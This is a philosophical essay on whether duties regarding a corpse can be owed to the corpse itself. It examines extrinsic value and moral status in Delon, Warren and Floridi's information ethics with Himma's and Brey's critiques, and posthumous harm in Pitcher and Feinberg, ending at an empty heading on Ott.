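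The philosopher Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen allows for the same combination in *The Value Gap* (2022), with the phrase "for its own sake for a's sake". In *Is It Fitting To Divide Value?*, a review of the book, Perrine explains that the first "sake" means that we do not favour the thing as a means to something else of value, and the second names the person for whom we favour it. A widow who keeps her husband's watch wound might value the watch for its own sake, for his sake. Perrine worries that this may be incoherent. If valuing the watch for its own sake means valuing it in isolation from everything else, she cannot also value it in relation to her husband. But that is a version of Moore's isolation test, which anyone who accepts extrinsic final value has already rejected.

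Chappell's account fits mementos better than it fits O'Neill's untouched wilderness. It is odd to call a place nobody could ever visit valuable for our sakes. One could instead call it valuable for the sake of the world, which is better for containing it. Chappell notes that some consequentialists would say this even of people. On their view, we should make people better off in order to make the world better, and only the world as a whole is of ultimate concern. Yet hardly anyone would say that we owe our duties to the world. So even if a corpse or a wilderness were of ultimate concern, we would need a further argument to show that we owed it anything.

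We could repair the argument by adding interests to the missing premise. If people have a duty to treat a thing well because of its interests, they plausibly owe that duty to the thing, despite Kamm's bird example. DeGrazia and Millum hold a similar view, that all beings with interests have moral status and nothing else does. But the repaired argument works only for things with interests, so it no longer applies to the husband's body.

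### Delon's argument about animals

Extrinsic value might still affect what we owe to beings that do have interests. Delon (2014), in *Moral Status, Final Value, and Extrinsic Properties*, argues that it does. He argues against moral individualism, whose best-known defenders are James Rachels and Jeff McMahan. On this view, how we may treat an individual depends on its own characteristics and not on the groups it belongs to. *Against Moral Intrinsicalism* (Delon 2015), a longer version of the argument, contrasts individualism with how people treat mice. People name and cherish pet mice, look after laboratory mice in batches before experimenting on them, and poison the mice in the kitchen. An individualist thinks that similar mice have the same moral status wherever they live.

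McMahan excludes relations as a basis for moral status because he thinks moral status must matter to everyone. If a child has moral status, every agent has a reason not to harm her, whereas the fact that she is your daughter gives special reasons only to you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with an imaginary Martian, who would have no such reason to spare human babies if their status came only from belonging to the same community as other humans.

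Delon's argument has four premises:

- If something has moral status, it has final value.
- Its moral status depends on the properties that give it final value.
- Some things have final value because of extrinsic properties.
- Some of those things have moral status.

He concludes that the moral status of some beings depends partly on their extrinsic properties. He defends the first premise by pointing out that when we fulfil our duties to a pig, we consider it for its own sake and not for the farmer's. He supports the second by claiming that value and duty depend on the same facts. A pig is valuable because it feels and has a rich social life, and these facts also determine what counts as harming it. He relies for the third on Kagan, on Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, and on others who accept extrinsic final value.

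Delon in effect denies that everything with final value has moral status. Citing Kamm, he says that the *Mona Lisa* and the Taj Mahal have no welfare, so although we can fail to do what we ought to do *concerning* them, we *owe* them nothing.

The second of Delon's own premises is doubtful as it stands. Suppose that a horse has final value because Napoleon rode it into battle, just as his hat has final value because he wore it. The horse can suffer, so it also has moral status. If that status depended on everything that made the horse valuable, we would owe it something that we do not owe the horse in the next stall, which seems wrong. Delon could reply that a relation affects status only if people can endorse its importance impartially, a condition he imposes elsewhere. But the case for extrinsic moral status would then depend on finding relations that meet this condition.

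Delon offers two, one of which is vulnerability. A creature is vulnerable because of its circumstances, so an exact duplicate of it might be safe elsewhere. Fragility is different, because a vase is fragile owing to what it is made of, and its duplicate would be just as fragile anywhere. Delon takes the idea that some dispositions are extrinsic, as vulnerability is, from the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick. He thinks disability is another, since it depends partly on what facilities a society provides. Children and domesticated animals depend on others for protection, so we owe them protection that we do not owe to most adults or wild animals. Their vulnerability gives reasons to everyone, as McMahan requires.

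The other is a close relationship. Delon adopted a cat, and he owes her care that strangers do not owe her. But strangers should not stop him from giving it, and if he neglects her, anyone can recognise that he wrongs her and object. Parents, too, can look after their children only if there are schools and doctors, and if other people let them put their children first. Delon concludes that special relationships give everyone a reason to enable people to meet their special duties. He excludes discriminatory relationships, such as racial favouritism, and he denies that people can give a mountain a much higher status merely by regarding it as sacred.

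An individualist could accept nearly all of this but describe it differently. Suppose two identical swimmers are in the sea and a current catches one of them. The lifeguard has to swim out to her and not to the other, but it would be strange to say that the current raised her moral status. Both swimmers have the same claim to his concern, and their circumstances determine what it requires him to do. Delon would answer that moral status is just a set of obligations, so if the obligations differ, the status does too. The disagreement is therefore partly verbal. On either description, what we owe a creature depends partly on its surroundings, and the creature has to be capable of being harmed.

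Delon therefore offers little help to someone who believes in duties to corpses. He also says that final value cannot derive from the value of something else, although he counts Lincoln's pen and Diana's dress among his examples. The husband's body might not have final value by that standard, just as it might not on Tucker's view.

### Warren's many grounds

Mary Anne Warren's *Moral Status* (1997) allows relations as well as intrinsic properties to ground moral status. Warren thought that no single property explains moral status and proposed seven principles. The blog essay *Warren's Multi-criterial theory of moral status* classes three as resting on intrinsic properties and four on relations. The first three give status to living things, stronger status to sentient ones, and full rights to moral agents. One relational principle gives human beings who can feel but cannot act morally the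 same rights as moral agents. The other three concern things that matter to an ecosystem, animals that live in communities with people, and things to which other people attribute moral status.

On Warren's theory, Pierre, the essay author's pet parrot, has a stronger moral status than the wild birds in the garden because he belongs to a household. This relation adds to the status he already has because he is alive and can feel. A corpse has no such status, so a relation would have to create it.

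Warren allows such duties in the case of ecosystems. She says that we may accept moral obligations towards water, air and whole species, though we need not, and that accepting them does not commit us to thinking that these things have intrinsic value. But she grants that lifeless things cannot be harmed as living things can, and that it is implausible to insist that our obligations regarding them must be obligations towards them. Her reason for accepting such obligations anyway is that people might then take better care of the natural world, on which they depend.

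That may be a good reason to encourage people to think of rivers as having moral status, but it is not evidence that rivers have it. A doctor might get a patient to take his pills by telling him that he owes it to his liver, and this could work even if it were false. It is also hard to see what needs, interests or well-being air could have, yet Warren's own definition requires us to give weight to these in anything with moral status, because they matter in their own right.

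The last of Warren's principles, the Transitivity of Respect, looks more promising for corpses. It requires moral agents, within limits, to respect one another's attributions of moral status. The essay applies it to the Buddhas of Bamiyan, two giant sixth-century statues that the Taliban blew up in 2001. Many Buddhists considered the statues sacred, while the Taliban considered them idols. Warren would ask each side to consider the other's reasons fairly, though she lets people reject attributions that are cruel or irrational. The essay objects that she offers no satisfactory way to decide between conflicting attributions.

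A more basic problem with using the principle to support direct duties is that it requires agents to respect *one another's* attributions. If the Taliban violated it, the obvious victims are the people whose beliefs they ignored. The essay nevertheless concludes that the statues can become moral patients, even though it says that the duty not to damage someone's bicycle is owed to its owner. By the same reasoning, the duty not to blow up the statues would be owed to the people who revered them.

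Warnock, reviewing the book for *Times Higher Education*, thought that having many criteria fits how most people feel. That is probably true, but people can feel that a statue deserves protection without having a view on whether they owe that protection to the statue.

### Would the duty vanish with the relation?

The gap in the argument affects intrinsic and extrinsic value equally, but another objection applies only to extrinsic value. If we owe a thing something because of its relations, the duty seems to end when the relations do. Suppose the people of a village love an old wooden figure and therefore owe it care. Their grandchildren find it ugly and forget about it. On this view, the grandchildren cannot wrong the figure, even though the figure itself has not changed. Moral standing is supposed to protect a thing from people who do not care about it, but standing that depended on being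 loved would disappear once people stopped caring.

McMahan uses a similar argument against the view that an animal's status depends on what is normal for its species. He imagines scientists creating "Superchimps" with greatly enhanced minds. If these came to outnumber ordinary chimpanzees, the species norm would rise, and on this view ordinary chimpanzees would gain a higher status although nothing about them had changed.

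Whether a property is extrinsic and whether a thing can lose it are separate questions, so the fact that a property is extrinsic does not show that it is too insecure to support moral standing. The table gives an example of each combination, and the last example uses the body of a dead woman called Mary.

| | A thing can lose it | A thing cannot lose it while it exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrinsic** | being sentient | being a material object |
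| **Extrinsic** | being loved by someone alive | having been Mary's body |

People can lose sentience through a brain injury, and those who base moral standing on sentience generally accept that a being can gain or lose standing. McMahan similarly says in *Killing Embryos for Stem Cell Research* (2007) that if you were once an embryo, your nature was then so different that your moral status was probably different too. By contrast, this body will have been Mary's for as long as it exists, even if her family moves away and her name wears off the stone.

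The objection therefore works best against relations that consist in somebody's present attitude, as in the case of the wooden figure. Defenders of the objection could say that what matters is whether a thing can lose its standing without changing in itself. Sentience passes this test because a thing cannot lose it without such a change, whereas a thing can stop being loved while staying the same. Having been Mary's body also passes, since the body can never lose that property.

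This answers the objection to historical relations, but does not show that they matter. Mary's body will also always be the body of someone who once lived near a post office, and nobody owes it anything for that. A relation can also become less important over time, even if it still holds. The body of a woman who died last week and the body of one who died in the Bronze Age are equally somebody's, but we may feel differently about them.

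### Promises and parents

A more direct reply to the objection is that many of the duties we owe directly to people depend on relations that could easily have been otherwise. Jonker's *In Defense of Directed Duties* gives the example of promising Stephanie to help her move house. He would not owe her this help if he had never promised, and she can release him at any moment. Parenthood is also contingent. A man might never have had his daughter, or might have given her up for adoption, but he owes her a great deal that he does not owe to other people's children.

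The reply shows that a duty can be contingent and still be direct. But Stephanie and the daughter are people we can wrong anyway. If Jonker broke Stephanie's furniture on purpose, he would wrong her whether or not he had promised her anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry says that a parent has at least two reasons not to kill his child, one that everyone has because of the child's moral status and another because he is her parent. Warren likewise says that many of our obligations rest on promises, personal relationships, laws or past wrongs as well as on the moral status of those to whom we owe them.

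Promises and family ties, then, seem to add duties between parties who already have standing, but do not give standing to something that lacked it. Suppose a climber promises a mountain that he will return next year. If he doesn't return, he may have let himself down, but he has not wronged the mountain, because his promise did not make it something he could wrong.

This rejoinder is convincing about promises, because a promise normally needs someone to accept it. It is less conclusive about parenthood. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay holds that being someone's child is enough for full moral status. If a baby were born without the higher parts of the brain and would never be conscious, many parents would still feel that they owed the baby warmth and gentle handling. They would not accept that they were only being considerate to each other. If they are right, being someone's child can give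 a baby moral standing even if the baby is not sentient.

Critics find this implausible, at least when it comes to giving the baby the same protection as any other child. The parents may also have strong duties about the baby that they owe to no one, which would feel much the same to them. The rejoinder generalises from clear cases, and someone who thinks that we owe duties to corpses will say that it leaves out the disputed ones. That is true, but he still has no clear case on his own side, because every uncontroversial example of a relation that creates a direct duty involves someone who could be wronged even without that relation.

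### The last person and the locket

We can test whether a duty is really owed to other people by imagining that no other people exist. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley described the last man on Earth, who destroys every animal and plant he can. We can suppose that he kills them painlessly, and no human will suffer as a result. Routley thought that the man would still be acting wrongly and that the prevailing Western ethics could not explain why.

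Suppose the last woman alive finds a locket in an abandoned house, with a curl of a child's hair inside. She doesn't know whose it was, and she hammers it flat because she is bored. If this seems all right, the locket presumably mattered only because people might have cared about it. If it seems wrong, the reason can't be that she wronged the family's descendants or future museum visitors, because there won't be any.

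But this removes only the living and the unborn. Perhaps the woman wronged the mother as she was when she was alive and treasured the locket. Kant would say that the woman, like the vandal who smashes crystals, violated a duty to herself. Or perhaps she violated a duty owed to no one. Routley's case can therefore support the claim that a thing has value when nobody is left to value it, but it does not show that anyone owes the thing a duty.

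We can change the story to remove more of the candidates. Suppose the mother never minded what would become of the locket after her death, and the last woman melts it down to make a fish hook because she is hungry. Most of the unease disappears. If she killed a dog for food instead, we might forgive her, but we would still think that the dog had lost its life so that she could eat. With the locket, we may be sorry that the last trace of a child has gone, but that sorrow is about the child and what has been lost. It gives us no reason to think that the locket has been wronged.

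It also matters whose keepsake it is. If the locket had been a present from her own mother, the last woman might decide that she had carried it long enough and drop it into the sea. People do part with keepsakes this way, and it does not seem wrong. This would be hard to explain if she had a duty to the locket to keep it, since people cannot release themselves from duties they owe to another.

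## Does respect for a corpse show that every object has intrinsic value?

Someone who believes in duties to corpses need not argue from a body's history if the body has intrinsic value as it is. This view denies the third claim in the puzzle about the severed ear, that a corpse has no intrinsic moral value. Floridi defends a version of it in *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*. He thinks a corpse deserves some respect because everything that exists does, and his main evidence is the case of a baby called Mary.

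### A baby born brain-dead

Floridi argues against Kant's view that only free and rational beings have the worth Kant called dignity. He agrees that such beings deserve the most respect, but he raises the case of Mary, who is born brain-dead and will never make a choice. Most people feel that the hospital should still treat her with some respect. Floridi considers four things a Kantian might say about her and rejects them all.

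The bluntest answer is that Mary has no claim to respect. Floridi replies that people could then do as they liked with her organs without moral criticism. This does not quite follow. Kant denied that anyone owes a crystal anything but still thought it wrong to smash one for no reason, so a Kantian could condemn the careless use of Mary's organs without holding that anyone had a duty to Mary to leave them alone.

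The Kantian could also say that Mary might have been free, in the sense that supposing so involves no contradiction, but the same is true of a chicken. Or the Kantian could say that Mary has the potential for freedom because she is human, and that her condition merely prevents her from fulfilling it. Floridi answers that potential can be lost, as when a healthy man who could have become a marathon runner loses his legs. Finally, the Kantian could say that Mary, unlike the chicken, would have been free under normal circumstances. Floridi accepts this but thinks it shows only that she would have deserved respect under those circumstances.

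He concludes that we should look at what Mary still has instead of what she lacks. She shares some features with other living things, and we can respect her for those, though not as much as we respect a free agent. He describes her here as an organism capable of feelings, which is odd, since a brain-dead baby feels nothing. He then supposes that Mary is no longer alive at all. He thinks her corpse still has some intrinsic worth and a claim to respect because it is an "information object".

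### What is an information object?

The term comes from object-oriented programming, in which programmers package data together with the operations that go with them. Floridi explains it with a chess pawn, which has a colour, a position, and rules for how it moves, captures and gets promoted. If the wooden piece goes missing, the players can replace it with a cork, because for the purposes of the game the pawn is a bundle of data and rules, and the wood only marks its position.

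We can describe Mary as a particular individual, a human being, an animal or a physical body, and each description fits more things than the one before. Floridi calls these levels of abstraction. At the informational level, we describe Mary only as a bundle of properties and ways of behaving, and that description fits everything. Floridi holds that everything it fits has at least a minimal intrinsic value, and that only logically impossible objects, such as round squares, have none.

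This value is slight, and other considerations can override it. Floridi says it would be silly to call the destruction of an old copy of a database a moral crime. But if two worlds differed only in that somebody had destroyed a unique database in one of them, he thinks the world that still had the database would be slightly better. Someone could agree with that, however, without thinking that anyone owes the database anything.

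Floridi uses "extrinsic value" unusually narrowly. After setting aside instrumental and emotional value, he calls a thing's value extrinsic, or symbolic, if people respect the thing *as* something else, such as a piece of cloth as a flag or a man as a police officer. He points out that things can gain and lose this value. His scheme omits value that comes from a relation such as having been a certain person's body. That relation does not make a corpse a symbol, and the corpse can never lose it. Anyone who relies on the scheme may therefore conclude too quickly that a corpse's value must be intrinsic if it is not instrumental, emotional or symbolic.

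### From harm to damage

Floridi adapts his second argument from the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor, who argued in the 1980s that all living things, including plants, deserve moral respect. In Floridi's outline of Taylor's argument, a thing has intrinsic value if and only if it has a good of its own (so that we can benefit or harm it) and its flourishing is a good thing. Living things meet both conditions, and lifeless things meet neither.

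Floridi thinks these conditions are too strict. God, if God exists, deserves respect, though nobody could benefit or harm God. A great statue seems to deserve some respect as well. Nor do the conditions pick out living things, since a company or a political party can flourish too. He suggests that harm and benefit are only the biological forms of damage and enhancement, and he revises the argument accordingly:

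1. A thing is subject to moral respect if and only if it has intrinsic value.
2. A thing has intrinsic value if and only if it is possible to damage or enhance it, and its existence as the thing it is is good.
3. Everything that exists meets both conditions.
4. So everything that exists has some intrinsic value and is subject to some moral respect.

Himma objects that Floridi does not defend the third step. Anybody who doubts that a heap of garbage has intrinsic value will also doubt that its existence is a good thing. Himma adds that Floridi hints, without argument, that harming a thing and damaging it do not differ in any morally important way. There does seem to be such a difference, because whether we have damaged a thing often depends on what somebody wants it for. Splitting a log ruins it as a bench but improves it as firewood, and which use you had in mind makes no difference to the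 log.

Corpses are an especially awkward case for the revised argument. Floridi appeals to Homer's *Iliad*, in which Achilles kills Hector and drags his body behind a chariot. In the last book the god Apollo protests that Achilles is outraging "the senseless clay", and Floridi takes this to show that Hector's body deserves a minimal respect. But Apollo also objects on other grounds in the same speech, reminding the gods that Hector used to burn offerings to them and that his wife, mother, son and father are waiting to give him a funeral.

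Achilles doesn't even damage Hector's body, because the gods protect it from tearing and decay. The Trojans destroy it on a funeral pyre, which is the honour Apollo wanted for it. If respecting a corpse meant not damaging it, Achilles would have shown more respect than the mourners. Floridi could say that other considerations outweigh the loss when people cremate a body. But the Trojans hardly seem to be doing the body a small wrong for the sake of some greater good, since burning it is how they show respect.

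### Himma's reconstruction

Himma takes Mary to be dead, so that the question is about her corpse, and sets out Floridi's main argument in five steps:

1. Mary has moral standing and is entitled to respect.
2. If moral standing belongs only to rational beings, sentient beings, living things and ecosystems, then Mary does not have it.
3. So moral standing does not belong only to these.
4. The only other possible explanation of Mary's standing is that she deserves respect as an information object.
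5. So Mary deserves respect as an information object.

Himma doubts the second step because theories that centre on persons can explain respect for corpses. Their supporters usually hold that respecting people includes respecting their bodies and their wills after they die. If Mary's brain developed the structures needed for rational thought before it failed, she was a person for a while, and these theories can explain respect for her corpse as they do for anyone else's. Himma adds that such a theory could also count potential persons, and would then cover a foetus that died early in pregnancy.

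This leaves out a baby whose genes never allowed the higher parts of the brain to form, since she was never a potential person. Many people may, as Himma says, have no clear intuitions about the moral standing of such babies, but most would be quite sure that the hospital should not throw the body out with the rubbish.

Himma thinks the fourth step is wrong too, because there are other explanations. Some religious people believe that mistreating Mary's body can harm her surviving soul, or that her body deserves respect because God made and loves it. One could also say that being a material thing is enough for moral standing. Himma does not find this very intuitive, but he thinks it is more plausible than the idea that Mary's standing comes from her nature as an information object.

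His more serious objection to the fourth step is that the theory does not fit how people treat the dead. People usually bury a stillborn child, rarely bury a miscarried foetus, and never hold a funeral for a rock. Yet all three are information objects to the same degree. A full description of the stillborn child would include a developed nervous system, and a description of the foetus would not. But if this justifies the difference in treatment, it is surely because the child had the nervous system, not because the description includes it.

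Floridi can say that being an information object gives Mary a minimum of value and that other features add to it, since he does not claim that it is the only source of value. Himma replies that people who have never heard of information objects can appeal to those other features too. This weakens Floridi's case because, if Mary's corpse deserves whatever a rock deserves and a great deal more, our intuition about Mary is almost entirely about the extra. Whatever explains the extra might explain all of the respect we think she deserves, and in that case her corpse gives us no reason to respect the rock.

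### Giving up the premise about Mary

Himma also questions the argument's strategy. Even if Floridi's theory were the only way to explain Mary's moral standing, we could decide that she has no standing instead of accepting the theory.

He does not think this would be unreasonable. Many of his ethics students, especially those who think death completely ends a person, stop believing on reflection that we owe the dead anything. They explain the usual practices by duties to friends and relatives, or by the good effects of the practices. For example, people may work harder to save for their families if they expect others to carry out their wills. These explanations justify burying Mary properly, but they imply that her parents are mistaken if they think we owe the burial to her body.

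Himma shares the intuition that we owe respect to a human corpse, but he is more confident that he owes nothing to rocks, nuclear weapons or heaps of garbage. He thinks the theory might even imply duties to things that never existed, since we can describe the son that a childless woman might have had. He would give up the duty to the corpse if keeping it required accepting all of these other duties.

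Other people might choose differently, and Floridi's argument gives them no basis for choosing. He would need some independent reason to think that ordinary objects deserve respect. Himma contrasts this with the usual argument about animals, which starts from the conviction that cruelty to them is wrong. The step from that conviction to the view that animals have interests that count is short, much shorter than the step from respect for a dead baby to the view that everything in the universe has intrinsic value.

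### Brey's alternative

Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, is more sympathetic to Floridi. He agrees that Kant defined too narrowly what deserves respect, and that at least some lifeless objects deserve it. But he thinks Floridi is wrong to infer that these objects have intrinsic value and to generalise from them to everything.

Floridi himself says that people respect a flag for its symbolic value, so respect does not always require intrinsic value. Brey adds that an object can deserve respect because it is useful to someone else, like a hammer, or because someone else is attached to it, like a present from a lover. People may respect a rock formation as a gift from God, or an old building as an expression of national identity. Even if all these things had intrinsic value, Brey sees no reason why it should come from one shared feature, since a tree and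 a cathedral could be valuable for different reasons.

He therefore proposes to rebuild Floridi's theory around respect instead of intrinsic value. Many, though perhaps not all, lifeless things would deserve respect for their symbolic, instrumental or emotional value. Mary's corpse could deserve respect because of what it means to her parents.

It is not clear that Brey can accept this position, which seems to keep the claim that we owe respect to the corpse itself while allowing duties to things without intrinsic value. He says that we respect other people's belongings for the sake of the owners, not the objects. He also says that deserving respect is sufficient for being a moral patient. If a moral patient is something to which we can owe a duty, it is hard to see how both claims can be right.

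Suppose you borrow your neighbour's hammer and leave it out in the rain. You have not treated the hammer with respect, in Brey's sense, but you owe the apology to your neighbour. If the hammer were a moral patient, it would be a strange one. Everyone would have to respect it except its owner, who could scrap it whenever he liked, and it would stop being a patient once neither he nor anyone else wanted it.

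Brey does not contradict himself, because he introduces moral patients as things that deserve moral consideration or respect, whether or not anyone owes them anything. The hammer is a moral patient in this weak sense, but it lacks moral standing as Himma defines it, and on Brey's account so does Mary's corpse. The duties in his revised theory are indirect, since he describes them as duties to treat information with respect for the sake of particular people or animals, or of humanity as a whole. His position is therefore closer to that of Himma's students, who deny that we owe the corpse anything, even though he seems to deny that only things with intrinsic value can be owed anything.

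His criticism of Floridi's inference does not depend on this proposal. If people can deserve to have their hammers and love letters respected, then we cannot infer that an object has intrinsic value just because we should respect it.

### Floridi's replies

Floridi (2008), in *Information Ethics*, replies that Brey has reversed Floridi's reasoning. Floridi meant that things deserve respect *because* they have intrinsic value, not that anything that deserves respect must have intrinsic value. Similarly, someone who says his car won't start because the battery is flat is not saying that every car that won't start has a flat battery.

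The distinction is real, but it weakens Floridi's own case. He begins his revised version of Taylor's argument by claiming that a thing is subject to moral respect if and only if it has intrinsic value, which includes the inference he now calls untenable. He could reply that this claim concerns only respect for a thing in itself, not respect for it as a symbol or as somebody's property. But his critics doubt that Mary's corpse deserves respect in itself, so he would first have to show that these other reasons don't explain why we should respect it.

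Floridi also tries to shift the burden of proof. He says that since we lack arguments against the intrinsic value of things, we should treat everything as worthy of respect until "proven guilty". Brey had said that we need good reasons to start valuing things that people do not normally value for their own sake. Floridi replies that people have often failed to value slaves, women and foreigners, and that it would be odd to presume this attitude right until proven wrong. He adds that we may need a reason to start hating something, but not to start loving it.

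He is right that what people normally value settles very little. Still, critics of slavery could point to something slave owners ignored, such as the slaves' suffering, and nobody has pointed to anything similar in gravel. The comparison with love does not help much either, because loving gravel need not restrict anyone, whereas a duty to gravel would require builders to justify crushing it. Courts presume that defendants are innocent partly because convicting an innocent person wrongs him. We cannot extend that presumption to gravel without assuming that we can wrong it.

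Floridi (2009), in *Understanding Information Ethics*, defends this negative way of arguing by comparing it to the rule of elementary logic that a claim is true if it is not false. But we can lack an argument against a claim without knowing that it isn't false. For example, nobody has a good argument against the claim that the number of stars is even or the claim that it is odd, yet they can't both be true.

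Floridi's reply about equality is better. Brey had objected that the theory makes a human being no more valuable than a vat of toxic waste, because both are information objects. Floridi answers that all things could have some value without being equally valuable, just as all physical things take up space without being the same size.

This answers Brey but not Himma's question about the stillborn child and the rock, and neither set of replies mentions Himma by name. To answer that question, Floridi needs to say what gives one thing more value than another. He proposes that a thing has a higher status the more it contributes to the welfare of the "infosphere", by which he means the whole of reality understood as information. This is a surprising measure for a theory of intrinsic value, since how much a thing contributes to the rest of reality depends on its relations to other things. It also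 gives strange results, since the database behind a railway timetable probably contributes more than a stillborn child does, but hardly anyone would think the database deserved more respect.

Floridi has a better answer to another of Himma's objections. Himma had understood an information object as a set of propositions that describe a thing. Sets of propositions are abstract, like numbers, so nobody could damage one by mutilating a body or wiping a disk, and a duty not to damage them would be impossible to break. Floridi says that by information objects he does not mean descriptions but the things themselves, understood informationally. (He had invited the misunderstanding by calling the real pawn a mental entity and not a material one.)

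If that is what he means, however, the theory hardly needs the concept of information, because Mary's corpse has value just by existing, as does everything else. Floridi more or less accepts this. He places himself in a tradition that includes Plato and Spinoza, who closely connect goodness and being, and he admits that their company doesn't guarantee he is right. His conclusion will seem natural to someone who already believes that existence is good in itself, but the case of Mary would not persuade anyone else.

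### A trust for the whole world

Floridi tries to explain the source of duties to all these things with an idea he calls the "ontic trust". In English law, someone who sets up a trust hands over property to trustees, who look after it for the benefit of others. Floridi imagines a trust that covers all of reality. The donors are all past and present generations of agents, the trustees are the agents who exist now, and the beneficiaries are all present and future agents and patients. Nobody signs anything, but he thinks that everyone who comes into existence depends on what already exists and should therefore care for it.

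This is an attractive way to think about what we inherit, but it does not explain how we could owe anything to a corpse. Suppose a grandmother leaves a house in trust for her grandchildren. The trustees have duties about the house, such as repairing the roof, but they owe these duties to the grandchildren. In Floridi's trust, present agents and patients are both part of the property and among the beneficiaries. A corpse is part of what the living have to look after, but we would have no reason to count it as a beneficiary too unless we already thought we could owe it something.

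Floridi could reply that leaving it out assumes that only people matter. He objects in a similar way to Brey's proposal, which he considers conservative, anthropocentric and likely to set ethics back by several decades. The charge of anthropocentrism is unfair, because Brey allows respect for objects for the sake of animals as well as people. A conservative theory can also be right about who is owed a duty.

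Capurro (2008), in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, goes further than Brey and argues that value arises from our relationships with one another, much as prices arise from trade, and is not a property of things. In response, Floridi asks whether you would have no value if nobody valued you. Surely you would still matter. But unlike a pebble, a person whom nobody values can suffer and has a life to lose, so we can explain why that person matters without supposing that every object does.

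### A copy of Mary

If the respect due to Mary's corpse came from its intrinsic value, an exact duplicate would deserve just as much respect. But Mary's parents, like the widow, would not want to bury a duplicate. Some people might feel uneasy about throwing it away, since it would look just like a baby, but few would think it deserved a funeral as much as Mary's corpse did.

Most of what people feel about Mary's corpse therefore seems to depend on whose body it was. This is extrinsic value in the ordinary sense, though not in Floridi's. It could ground a duty owed to her parents or to no one, and perhaps even one owed to the corpse, but the case doesn't show which. The case does make it hard to believe that we may treat a human body however we like once it is no longer a rational being. But it doesn't support the idea that we owe anything to the duplicate, let alone to a rock.

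Mary is also an unusual example because she never wanted anything, so she had no wishes about her burial for anyone to ignore. Hector, by contrast, begged Achilles as he lay dying to return his body to his family, and Achilles refused.

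## Are duties about a corpse owed to the person who died?

Hector asked for his body to be treated one way, and Achilles did the opposite. We naturally say that Achilles wronged Hector. If he did, Achilles had a duty about the corpse that he owed to Hector, which makes it an indirect duty. This is the most common alternative to the view that we owe duties to corpses themselves. It appeals to people who doubt that a corpse has moral standing but also doubt that only the mourners matter.

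Hector was already dead when Achilles tied the body to his chariot. If death is the end of a person, there was no longer anyone for Achilles to wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of the subject. In *Posthumous Harm*, Heathwood (2026) states it by adapting an old argument of Epicurus that while we exist, the events after our death have not happened, and when they happen, we no longer exist. Scarre opens *The interests of the dead* with a passage in which the philosopher Ernest Partridge complains that after a death the phrase "harm to" contains a preposition without an object.

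### Mrs White's business

George Pitcher gave the best-known answer in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984). He imagined a Mrs White who builds up a business and hopes it will long outlast her as a monument to her skill. It collapses soon after she dies. Pitcher pointed out that "the dead Mrs White" can mean either her remains or the woman she was while alive, the ante-mortem Mrs White. The collapse does not affect her remains, but Pitcher held that it harms the ante-mortem Mrs White because it defeats something she wanted.

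This sounds odd partly because people assume that a harm must change its victim, or at least come to her notice. Pitcher rejected both assumptions, and so does Ott in *Are There Duties To The Dead?*, even though Ott thinks we owe the dead nothing. If your daughter dies in India and you never hear of it, you have suffered a terrible misfortune, although your body and mind are unchanged. Joel Feinberg, who came to share Pitcher's view, imagined that Mrs White's business fails shortly before her death and her friends hide the news. She dies contented, but most people would say that things had gone badly for her. Feinberg thought that if her ignorance makes no difference to whether the failure harms her, neither would her death.

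The example doesn't support that last step, because in Feinberg's version Mrs White is still alive when the business fails. It shows that she need not feel a harm to suffer it, but not that she need not exist. In the 1970s Feinberg tried to fill this gap by saying that her interests survive her and are the real victims. He gave this up in *Harm to Others* (1984) because it made each interest sound like "a little person in its own right". According to Heathwood, Daniel Sperling instead posits a non-material "Human Subject" that always exists, and Christopher Frugé once suggested that the dead continue as abstract objects. It is hard to see how an abstract object could be badly off, or why Mrs White should care if it were.

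Pitcher's answer avoids these problems because the victim in his example is an ordinary woman who existed and cared about her business. Kant seems to have held a similar view about slander. He wrote that someone who tells an evil lie about him a hundred years from now "injures me right now".

### Can the present harm the past?

The usual objection is that the business collapsed after her death, so the collapse could harm her only by affecting the past. Ott compares this to reaching back through the decades and punching his great-grandfather on the nose.

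Defenders reply that a later event can make something true of an earlier time without causing anything to happen then. In Heathwood's example, Mia smokes a cigarette and announces that it is her last, but five years later she smokes another. Her lapse makes it true that the earlier cigarette was not her last, without changing that cigarette. Similarly, suppose Zed wants his family to cremate him, but they bury him instead. Because his wish is about what happens after his death, whether it comes true depends on what his family does then. If it is bad for a person to have a wish that will not come true, the burial makes it true that Zed was badly off in this respect. Feinberg said that this was true all along and that we discover it only afterwards.

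Critics accept this kind of dependence in general but deny that harm works that way. Münch, Müller-Salo and Schwarz (2023), in *How to conceive the dignity of the dead?*, report an exchange about two people who shoot each other. The first dies within minutes and the second dies of the wound a day later. The second death makes it true that the first person was a killer, even though that person was already dead. But the critics say that being a victim of harm is different, because a victim must at least be able to be affected. David Velleman argues similarly that how well off someone is now is a fact about the present, not about its relation to the future.

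The dispute is therefore about well-being rather than causation. If only experiences can be good or bad for us, the burial did not harm Zed. But then a man whose wife deceives him for forty years is no worse off either, as long as he never finds out and the deception never affects how she treats him. Someone who thinks the man is worse off, because his life is not what he wants it to be, cannot deny that the burial harmed Zed just by saying that causes come before effects.

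Ott tries to show that the view is still absurd. He gives Mrs White a twin sister, Mrs Black. Both are born healthy in 1960, but a gardening accident will paralyse Mrs White in 2015. If future events can harm people now, Ott says, Mrs White is already worse off than her sister in 1960. Defenders can avoid this result because newborns have no wishes about the distant future. They can also say that, on any view, most of what is bad about paralysis begins with the accident. But they seem committed to saying that if Mrs White hopes at ten to walk all her life, she is already slightly worse off than her equally healthy twin, which is hard to believe.

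Some philosophers respond that harm after death has no date. On their view, the burial made Zed's life go worse, but he was not worse off at any time. Heathwood finds it suspiciously convenient to say this only about harms after death, since a headache is clearly bad for us while we have it. This is a difficulty for the theory of harm, but it matters less for the theory of duty. If the family wronged Zed, they acted wrongly on the day they buried him, whatever date we give the harm.

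Ott also claims that Pitcher and Feinberg need determinism, because otherwise it would not yet be true that the business will fail. This seems mistaken, since it may be true today that a coin will land heads tomorrow, even if nothing today settles how it will land. Someone who denies that such truths about the future exist can say, as Heathwood notes, that Zed's wish became a defeated wish only when the family buried him.

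### Ott's case against duties to the dead

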